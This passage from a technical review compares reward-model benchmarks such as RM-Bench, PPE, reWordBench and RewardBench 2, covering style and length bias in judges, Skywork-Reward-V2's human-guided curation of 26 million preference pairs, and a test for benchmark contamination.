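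Across the 14 other reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is about −0.7. The correlation is negative because the three highest scorers were all built on Llama Instruct, so it shouldn't be read as a general law. It does show that a developer who downloads the top model from a leaderboard could end up with one that works badly for PPO.

RewardBench 2 recommends training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model. This requires the preference data, which open weights don't include, so Nvidia's release of the HelpSteer datasets helps. The lineage effect may also explain part of Nvidia's PPO results. The reward model that improved Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct started from that same model, while the one that made it worse started from the older Llama 3 70B.

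All of this evidence comes from PPO on one model with 8 billion parameters, and every reward model had to use the same tokenizer. The team reported only the best intermediate version from each set of runs, which may have hidden some differences between reward models. They did not test a prompted judge as the source of rewards. Such a judge is usually a large model from another company, so its lineage differs from that of the model being trained. We don't yet know whether it would have the same problem, which matters to any developer considering Gemini for reinforcement learning because of its benchmark scores.

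The experiments also did not test the filtering of training data, since none of them trained a model on responses that a reward model had selected. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, says the benchmark helps users choose a model for data filtering as well as for best-of-N. The best-of-N result makes this plausible, because rejection sampling selects responses in the same way.

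### What PPE and RMB add

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) checked an earlier benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by running reinforcement learning. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, they trained a language model with several reward models and put the results on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, to see which reward model had been most useful. Among the leading reward models, they found that scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with success in this test.

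PPE has two parts, and neither relies on language models for its labels. One has 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 models and more than 121 languages. The other has 2,555 prompts from established tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, code and following precise instructions. For each prompt, a single model wrote 32 responses, and programs marked each one right or wrong. The judge therefore has to tell apart responses in a similar style, much as it would during reinforcement learning. The drawback is that developers also use these tests to evaluate their chat models, an overlap that RewardBench 2 tries to avoid.

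Frick and colleagues compared reward models directly with prompted judges on pairs of one right and one wrong response. They ran each prompted judge with two sets of instructions, named after the chat benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and reported both results.

| Judge | Type | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | Reward model | 69 |
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard instructions | Prompted judge | 68 |
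| GPT-4o-mini, Arena-Hard instructions | Prompted judge | 63 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Reward model | 61 |
| Claude 3.5, AlpacaEval instructions | Prompted judge | 59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval instructions | Prompted judge | 56 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 56 |

Claude 3.5 almost matches the best reward model with one set of instructions but falls behind Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward with the other. A comparison that used only one set could have favored either kind of judge, depending on the set. On Python problems, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward picked the right solution in 49% of pairs, no better than chance, although it had done well on the code in the first RewardBench. So Nvidia was probably right to use a different judge for its synthetic code.

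RMB, also from 2024, has a broader range of tasks, covering 49 real-world scenarios according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Like RewardBench 2, it uses WildChat prompts and includes comparisons among more than two responses, but a prompted judge decided which responses were better. A high score therefore means agreement with that judge, so the concern about labels that favour prompted judges is more serious for RMB than for RewardBench 2.

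Using PPE instead of RewardBench 2 would not have prevented the lineage problem. When Malik and colleagues ran their 17 reward models on PPE, the Llama-based model that had improved Tulu by only 0.4 points scored highest on the correctness part, at 64.6.

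## RM-Bench: judging substance when style differs

A judge may pick the correct response only because it is longer or better formatted. Many benchmarks can't detect this because their better responses come from stronger models and also look better. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote each correct and each wrong response in three styles and compared every correct version with every wrong one, which separates the effect of style from that of substance.

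### How the benchmark varies style

GPT-4o wrote almost all the responses, including the wrong ones, so a judge can't succeed by recognising a stronger model. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert a factual error into its own correct answer, using a prompt with 23 examples of corrupted sentences. They kept the 183 of 519 prompts for which annotators confirmed that the original was correct and the error was real. (A table in the paper gives 129, but the published chat percentages fit 183.) For 529 math and 228 coding problems, the researchers sampled several answers and used answer keys or unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one. The 441 safety prompts include harmless questions, where refusing is wrong, and dangerous requests, where complying is wrong.

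GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. The researchers had it strip the formatting to make a plain detailed version, then summarise that to make a concise one. In chat, the correct answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in these three styles. Three correct and three wrong versions give nine comparisons for each prompt:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
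|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response is more elaborate than the wrong one in Easy comparisons, plainer in Hard comparisons, and similar in style in Normal comparisons. A judge that ignored style would score about the same in all three conditions, while one that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. Even in Normal comparisons, detailed wrong answers in chat average 406 tokens, 55 more than the correct ones, so a preference for length lowers a judge's accuracy there too.

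### One item in all three conditions

One chat prompt is "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" The correct answers explain that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, in which the cat is both alive and dead until someone observes it. The wrong answers attribute this to quantum entanglement, a link between particles. The concise correct and wrong answers differ only in that word. The detailed versions add history, and the Markdown versions add headings and a description of the sealed box.

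In a Normal comparison, the correct and wrong answers are both concise. In a Hard comparison, the correct answer is concise, while the wrong one might have headings. An Easy comparison swaps these styles.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also scored short answers to this question with URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an open reward model. The correct answer scored 4.48, only 0.01 more than the wrong one. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score from 4.47 to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

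If the same clause added as much to the correct answer, that answer would score 4.67 and beat the short wrong one by 0.20. The reward model would then pass the Easy comparison comfortably, even though the error itself barely lowered the score. A developer who kept only answers scoring above 4.5 would discard the short correct answer and keep the long wrong one.

### Results for open reward models

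*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports accuracy by condition for its own reward models and earlier ones. The last column is the difference between Easy and Hard accuracy.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 72.2 | 44.4 |
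| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 10.5 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 often scores the correct answer higher when the styles match, but it does worse than chance on Hard, where the wrong answer's more elaborate style outweighs the difference in correctness. INF-ORM loses 26.0 points between Normal and Hard according to the paper's table, though the paper's text says 36. INF-ORM also beats Nemotron-4-340B-Reward by almost six points overall but scores lower on Hard, so a developer whose data contains wrong responses that tend to be long might do better with Nemotron.

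The Hard score is an average over four domains, so a high safety score can raise it a lot. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the original RM-Bench ranking, scored 46.6 on Hard overall but only 33.9 in chat, 28.4 in math and 30.7 in code, which implies a safety score of about 93. A judge can tell a refusal from a harmful answer whatever the formatting, but a wrong step in a proof is much easier to miss.

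Nvidia claimed early on that learning from ratings makes a reward model less prone to favour long responses. Its 340B model, which learned only from ratings, has a gap of 24.9 points, compared with 44.4 for the 70B successor, which also learned from comparisons. The two also differ in base model and data, so the training method may not explain the difference.

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested the mechanism Nvidia proposed by plotting the 340B model's correctness scores against its verbosity scores. Correct and wrong responses were clearly separated only on safety prompts. In math and code they overlapped heavily, so a separate verbosity output did not make the correctness output reliable.

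A model can also get a high Hard score because it is biased toward plain responses. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model whose response probabilities served as scores, got 57.5 on Easy and 69.4 on Hard. Its preference for plain responses would carry over to any data it filtered.

### Where the preference comes from

Much of the style preference comes from the training data. RM-Bench evaluates four 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 preference pairs sampled from a different dataset.

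| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 |
| Nectar | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 |

Their Normal scores lie within about seven points of one another, but their Hard scores range from 15.5 to 49.7. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes judges almost entirely by style. Human voters lean towards longer answers. In the PPE results of Frick and colleagues, a baseline called the "Naive Verbosity Model" agreed with 57.1% of human preferences on easier prompts, compared with 61.9% for the reward model InternLM2-20B-Reward.

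The preference also carries over to models trained with these judges. Liu, Yao and colleagues examined language models trained with PPO using each of the four reward models. The higher a reward model's Hard accuracy in chat, the less its language model's Arena Hard score depended on length and formatting. The correlation with results on math, code and safety tests was 0.55 for RM-Bench scores and 0.21 for the first RewardBench. With only four reward models, neither correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.51).

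### Do prompted judges avoid the problem?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues report overall RM-Bench scores of 73.1 for GPT-4o and 74.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both score slightly higher than Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and slightly lower than INF-ORM.

Their breakdown by condition covers only reward models, and Claude's overall score doesn't show how much style affects its judgments. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reward model, averages 74.4, almost the same as Claude, but scores 90.3 on Easy, 78.0 on Normal and 54.8 on Hard. A judge that scored 74.4 in every condition would have the same average and no style bias. Claude's scores by condition could fall between these two patterns or outside them.

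Newer general models appear to do better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 prompted judges on pairs from 17 sources, including RM-Bench. Kimi-K3, a recent open-weight model, agreed with 83.6% of the RM-Bench labels. This figure isn't split by condition, and it isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 73.1 because the researchers used their own selection of pairs.

Instructions don't give a developer full control over how much style counts. Cao and colleagues inferred how much weight each judge gives to particular qualities by predicting its overall choices from its separate judgements of those qualities. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. When they gave Qwen3.5-4B a rubric of the most important criteria, it agreed with the reference labels more often, but its inferred weights moved further from the ones that best predicted those labels. A rubric names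 the criteria, but the judge still decides how to weigh them when they conflict. Prompting may therefore reduce the effect of style, but there is no good evidence that prompting removes it.

### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Superficial features other than length and Markdown can also sway a judge. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the items of the first RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes are natural, such as paraphrases and typos. Others are more adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of correct code and "# good" to every line of buggy code.

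The team tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, and all of them lost accuracy on the altered items, in many cases falling below chance. In RewardBench's math section, where correct and incorrect responses are formatted differently, swapping the formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The scalar model that was best on the original items lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. The team did not test prompted judges, so these results can't show whether general models are more robust.

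Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They started from HelpSteer2's ratings, had Llama 3 70B Instruct paraphrase each response, and used the loss

loss = (score − human rating)² + α (score − score of the paraphrase)²

with α = 10. If a response scores 3.0 and its paraphrase 2.5, the second term is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, as large a penalty as missing the human rating by about 1.6 points. The table gives accuracy on the original items and then on the altered ones.

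| RewardBench category | Standard training | With the paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The extra term roughly halved the accuracy loss in the two chat categories. It helped less in Reasoning, and in Safety the new model was less accurate even on the altered items. Simply adding the paraphrases to the training data with the original ratings also helped, but less than the extra term did.

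The new reward model scored lower than the standard one on every category of the original benchmark, yet it selected better training data. The team sampled 64 responses to each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset, kept the one each reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned a language model on each reward model's selections. A prompted judge, Llama 3 70B Instruct, preferred the outputs of the model trained on the new reward model's selections. It also preferred the new reward model's choices in direct best-of-64 selection. Across these tests, the new reward model won up to 59% of comparisons. The same Llama model had written the paraphrases, so human judges would have made a stronger test. A stricter control for length did not change the outcome.

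### How style bias gets into filtered data

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs in which the correct response is plainer than the wrong one. If Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 performs as it does on RM-Bench, it will label 421 of them correctly. The other 579 would train a model to prefer the wrong answer.

In another 1,000 pairs, the correct response is the more elaborate one, and the reward model labels 889 of these correctly. Over all 2,000 pairs, it chooses the correct response in 889 + 421 = 1,310 (65.5%) and the more elaborate response in 889 + 579 = 1,468 (73.4%). Its labels therefore follow style more closely than correctness, even though the correct response is the more elaborate one in only half of the pairs.

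| Judge | Chosen response is correct | Chosen response is more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 55% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 73% | 69% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 69% | 62% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 66% | 73% |

Real datasets will have a different mix of pairs. If the correct response is the more elaborate one in 80% of pairs, the Skywork model's error rate falls from 34.5% to about 20%. But over half of the remaining errors come from the 20% of pairs with a plain correct answer, so the data would contain few good examples of brevity. Checking a random sample of labels could easily miss this problem. A developer should check pairs with a short chosen response separately from pairs with a long one.

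### What reduces the bias

A developer could rewrite all responses in the same style for scoring, then train on the originals. RM-Bench does not test this as a filtering method, but its Normal scores give an idea of the benefit. For a dataset split evenly between Easy and Hard pairs, accuracy would rise from 65.5% to 71.9% with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, from 73.1% to 80.0% with INF-ORM, and from 68.6% to 71.4% with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Rewriting requires a model call for every response and may introduce or remove errors.

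Cao and colleagues instead changed how much each quality counts, without changing the judge itself. They asked each prompted judge which of two responses had more of each of 87 attributes, then learned from reference labels how to weight the answers. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels from each source, the method beat a light form of fine-tuning on all four judges compared.

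RM-Bench inflates that average, since the other 16 datasets gained only 4.0 points on average. If each dataset counts equally, the gain on RM-Bench was about 29 points. Kimi-K3 reached 99.7% there. Cao and colleagues explain that clear style differences made the labels in their RM-Bench pairs easy to predict. The weights may have learned only which style went with the correct answer in that sample, in which case they would fail on pairs with the opposite pattern.

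The right weight for length also depends on the data, because longer responses tended to be preferred in Nectar and rejected in part of PPE. The full method takes a lot of compute, since judging 87 attributes in both orders requires 174 calls per pair.

*RewardAnything* describes a generative reward model that reads a written principle, such as a preference for concise language, along with the responses. The paper reports leading results on RM-Bench from giving the model a clear principle. The model was trained with reinforcement learning to follow such principles, so the result doesn't show that the same principle would work with an ordinary prompted judge.

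Better training data has produced the largest gains, but more varied data does not always help. In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 experiments, training on the multilingual comparisons alone gave a better RM-Bench score than training on the whole dataset. The Skywork reward models improved the most, from 49.3 on Hard for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 to 86.5 for its successor of the same size, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs.

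## Skywork-Reward-V2: better data against larger models

Skywork AI, owned by the Chinese technology company Kunlun, assembled those 26 million pairs because its researchers suspected that poor data was limiting open reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues report that a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, averages 85.8 over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averages 73.8 with almost nine times as many parameters.

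| Benchmark | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 96.4 | 1.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 7.6 |
| PPE, human votes | 64.2 | 77.3 | 13.1 |
| PPE, correctness | 64.4 | 83.4 | 19.0 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 86.4 | 15.9 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 80.0 | 9.8 |
| Average | 73.8 | 85.8 | 12.0 |

The gain on RewardBench is small because INF-ORM's score was already close to the maximum. The work appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. The 8B model still led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in March 2026, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026).

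The researchers had good reasons to doubt the existing preference data. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had been trained on very similar preference pairs. Scores on RewardBench had risen from about 80 to over 90 without consistent gains on newer tests. The team also trained a reward model on each of nearly 40 public preference datasets. The best dataset gave an average score of 69.4 over the seven benchmarks and Nvidia's HelpSteer3 gave 68.2. Combining all the datasets gave 68.9, no better than using the best one alone.

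### The first release: 80,000 pairs out of 378,000

Skywork had already tried careful selection on a much smaller scale. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) started from 378,000 public pairs. About 93% came from Magpie, a collection where Llama models wrote the prompts and five responses to each, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst. The team kept the Magpie pairs with the highest average ArmoRM scores, taking the top 30% in math and in code and the top 10% of the rest, which left about 80,000 pairs in all. A Gemma 2 27B model trained on these scored 93.8 on RewardBench, compared with 92.6 for all 378,000 pairs and 88.1 for an older public mix of 700,000. The choice of sources therefore raised the score more than the filtering did. ArmoRM often rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from the 70-billion-parameter versions, so the researchers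 corrected the order by hand, subtracting a little from the weaker models' scores. None of the seven alternative losses they tried beat the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

### Stage one: people check a small gold set

The second version draws on more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. The full pool, SynPref-40M, has 40 million pairs. Liu and colleagues treated all its existing labels as unverified and began by having language models write five notes on each pair in a smaller pool. The notes give the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what qualities the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair.

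Annotators then verified some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro but had to make the final decision themselves. Their labels form the gold set, which is used to test the reward model. The reward model is trained on a larger silver set labeled by language models.

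The reward model's mistakes on the gold set determine which new pairs to fetch. For each gold pair, the reward model's confidence in the correct label is

p = σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected))

and the number of similar pairs to fetch from the unverified pool is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.15 and the rejected one 2.00. The difference is −0.85, so p is about 0.3. The reward model has ranked the pair wrongly, so the system fetches eight similar pairs. If the scores were swapped, p would be about 0.7, and the system would fetch three pairs, because 8 × (1 − 0.7) = 2.4, which rounds up to three. For a pair that the model ranks correctly with 95% confidence, the system fetches only one. The number fetched jumps at p = 0.5, from four for a barely correct ranking to eight for a barely incorrect one.

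The system measures similarity by converting each pair's conversation and five notes, but not its responses, into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. If the reward model wrongly prefers a long answer to a question about tax law, the system fetches other pairs about tax law with similar criteria, but the responses in those pairs may differ in accuracy rather than length.

Language models then label the fetched pairs. For each pair, the system searches the gold set for similar pairs and adds up to eight of them to the instructions, with their human labels. Several models each judge the pair several times, with the responses in random order. The system combines each model's verdicts, then combines the results across models so that no single model's biases dominate. The team repeated the whole cycle eight times and collected about a million pairs.

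Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, did the human labeling over about nine months. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. The researchers say only that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, which is under 2% of the final 26 million.

### Stage two: reward models check existing labels

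The remaining tens of millions of pairs went through a second stage without human labelling, in which reward models filtered the existing labels. The filtering depends only on which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so it avoids the problem of comparing scores across prompts.

This step uses the best reward model from stage one, which was trained on the silver set, and a gold reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. If the stage-one model agrees with a pair's existing label, the pair skips language-model judging. Otherwise, language models judge the pair using gold examples, as before. In either case, the pair is kept only if the gold reward model also agrees with the label.

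| Gold reward model | Best stage-one model | Language models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | Agrees | Not needed | Keep |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Agree | Keep |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Disagree | Discard |
| Disagrees | Either | Either | Discard |

About 5 million pairs passed without any new notes or labels. Together, the two stages kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. For an experimental model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, the team also added discarded pairs with their labels flipped, so that the rejected response became the chosen one. That model averages 88.6.

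This kind of filter could reinforce its own errors, since it keeps the labels that already match a reward model's predictions. To check, the researchers asked people to judge random samples of the kept and flipped pairs.

| Filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation Skywork 8B and 27B models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best stage-one model | 78% | 79% |
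| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best stage-one model and gold reward model | 86% | 92% |

Most of the benefit comes from the gold reward model. Adding the other model improves agreement by only 2 to 4 points, and two ordinary reward models together are hardly better than guessing at which labels to flip. A pair of downloaded reward models, at least from that generation, is therefore unlikely to help a developer much in cleaning a dataset this way.

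By the same figures, people would agree with the original public labels in only about (0.86 × 26 + 0.08 × 14) / 40, or 59%, of cases, if the samples represent the whole pool. This estimate is rough because the researchers do not give the sample sizes. They also warn that they never rigorously assessed the discarded pool and that some of its pairs may be correct or useful.

### What each part of the curation added

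Liu and colleagues tested the components separately in the first round of stage one, because repeating the full process would have taken too long. They started from a reward model trained on the seed data, a filtered version of the earlier 80,000 pairs. Adding pairs that language models had curated without human guidance raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing language models similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points over unguided labelling.

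The benefit of human annotation depended on the information and tools annotators had. In a separate test, the seed model scored 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. With the five notes they raised it to 72.1, and with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models, to 74.2. The three groups of annotations covered different pairs, and reward models trained on those pairs before the annotation had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may not be real. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol came from people working with tools, so it is not evidence that people judge better than language models.

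Their agreement with the gold labels followed a similar pattern. On objective questions, language models alone agreed with 75% of the gold labels and unaided people with 81%. Language models with human guidance and retrieved examples reached 93%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to unaided people, because the gold labels came from annotators who had used language models.

Over more rounds, the differences grew. The table gives average benchmark scores from an early version of the dataset, before stage two.

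| Data | Seed data only | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by reward model and language models, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus flipped pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Uncurated data hardly helped, and even adding another 12 million uncurated pairs, at the scale of stage two, did not improve on the initial seed model. Flipping the labels of the discarded pairs added 4 points when people had guided the filter but only 0.3 when they had not. This makes sense, because flipping a label helps only if the filter was right to reject it, and flipping a correct label does more harm than discarding the pair.

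The weak result for unguided language models may not hold for newer models. The labellers in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models at scale. General models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody has repeated the experiment with current ones.

### The 8B model against its own labellers

The researchers combined all the language models from their annotation process into a single panel of prompted judges and ran it on the seven benchmarks. The panel averaged 86.0, about the same as the 85.8 of the 8B reward model, which was trained partly on labels from such models. The panel scored higher on the correctness part of PPE, where answers can be checked (89.6 against 83.4), but lower on RM-Bench (89.0 against 92.8) and RMB (82.6 against 86.4).

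This is a strong argument for using the reward model to filter large datasets, since it needs only one pass per response, while the panel needs many calls to several large models for each pair, some of them with web search. Single prompted judges from 2024 did much worse than the panel. GPT-4o averaged 70.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 70.8.

More recent prompted systems have roughly caught up. *Skill-RM* (2026), which packages evaluation criteria as a skill for a general language model, reports an average of 86.2 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and 84.1 with the 122-billion-parameter one. Skywork's 8B model averages 85.6 on the same three tests, by Skywork's own figures.

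### How much size still matters

The 8B model in the headline comparison is smaller than INF-ORM and was trained on different data, but a third model helps separate the effects of size and data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that INF-ORM's training data derives from Skywork's 80,000 pairs from 2024, with GPT-4o labels that give more weight to clearer preferences. Skywork had trained the third model, also an 8B reward model, on those pairs. All three models started from the Llama 3.1 Instruct series.

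| Reward model | Parameters | Training data | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8 billion | About 80,000 pairs | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | The same source, with strength labels | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 26 million curated pairs | 85.8 |

Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 4.7 points, some of which may come from the strength labels, while changing the data at a fixed size added 16.7. An outside experiment with Google's Gemma 2 is consistent with this. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma trained on the 2024 pairs scored 66.9 on RM-Bench, barely below the 67.6 of Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter version. When Liu and colleagues trained the same 9B model on their new data, it scored 86.1.

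The new data is better, but there is also more than 300 times as much of it, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of quality. A preliminary training run comes closer, because it used only about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million then available, and the 8B model still beat the best earlier 70B model on average. Quantity therefore can't explain the lead over INF-ORM, although it probably explains much of the further improvement.

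Model size still matters. In every family the researchers tried, larger models did better than smaller ones trained on the same data.

| Base model | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 92.8 |
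| Gemma 2 2B | 74.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.8 | 86.1 |

The 1.7B model's average of 75.2 is above INF-ORM's, and the 8B models score several points higher still. Skywork released no model above 8 billion parameters, and the largest it reports training on the new data is the 9B Gemma. Its researchers expected larger models to gain more but left them out because of the cost of training and running them. The evidence supports the claim that good data lets a small model beat a large one with poor data, but it does not show how a 70B model would do with the same 26 million pairs.

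### The unexplained lead of the Llama version

In the table, the Llama 3.1 8B version is 6.5 points ahead of the Qwen3 8B version on average and 10.2 points ahead on RM-Bench, even though the two are about the same size, were trained on the same pairs, and Qwen3 is newer by about a year. Most of the RM-Bench gap comes from the Hard comparisons, where the Llama version gets 86.5% right and the Qwen version 70.1%. Liu and colleagues do not explain the gap between the two models.

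Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, suggests that it could be a sign of contamination, meaning that test material got into the training data. On this hypothesis, something in the preference data interacts with what Llama 3.1 had already learned. Wang is the lead author of Nvidia's HelpSteer papers and so works on competing reward models, but he raises a fair question. (He puts the RM-Bench gap at 13.4 points. That matches the lead of the experimental 40M version, which had extra data.)

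Other base models make the gap between Llama and Qwen look less strange. Gemma 2 9B, also from 2024, scores between the two, closer to Llama on average. Llama has no obvious advantage at smaller sizes, where Llama 3.2 3B scores 81.1 on RM-Bench and Qwen3 4B scores 81.6. But Llama improves by almost 12 points between 3B and 8B, while Qwen improves by one point between 4B and 8B, so either the 8B Llama is unexpectedly good or the 8B Qwen is unexpectedly bad. Malik and colleagues showed that gaps of several points between base models are not unusual.

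The Llama version does not lead everywhere. The Qwen version did better on Huang and colleagues' Chinese legal pairs. The language may be one reason, and another may be that the Llama version's lead depends on the familiar benchmarks.

### Overlap with the benchmarks

Test material can get into preference data without anyone copying it. When Skywork released its first 80,000 pairs, the maintainers of RewardBench found that about 5,000 had prompts that overlapped with the benchmark. These came from a part of Magpie in which Llama 3.1 405B had written the prompts, and the maintainers suspected that the model had seen the test prompts in training and reproduced them. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs and retrained its models, and their RewardBench scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model. In their first report, Liu and colleagues guess that many of the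 removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. A shared prompt therefore does not necessarily raise a score, because the responses and labels may differ.

For the second version, the team removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with the first message of any benchmark prompt. It later searched for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, this time in the responses as well, and used a large Qwen model to dismiss matches that were just common phrases. According to Liu and colleagues, none of the new matches was real contamination.

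Wang points out that word matching can miss a paraphrased question or a multiple-choice question with its options in a different order. Outsiders would need the data to look for such cases, but Skywork had not released the 26 million pairs when he wrote in July 2025 and had no plans to. The first release had been open to this kind of check, which is how the overlap was found.

Wang therefore devised an indirect test. Prompts in JudgeBench's knowledge section include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times at the end, as in "KKKKK". He deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still contained its answer, so a judge that evaluates the content should score about the same as before.

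| Reward model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First generation, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First generation, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M version, which apparently relied on the template, lost 13.6 points, or 21 of the 154 questions, and fell behind the standard version. Its average of 88.6 is therefore somewhat suspect. The standard version, on which the headline claim rests, dropped no more than the older models, so there is no sign in this test that its lead over Qwen comes from relying on the template.

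Wang says the result does not prove contamination. The deleted instruction is also longer than 13 words, so Skywork's filter should have removed any pair whose prompt contained it word for word. If the filter worked as described, the 40M version must have picked up its sensitivity less directly.

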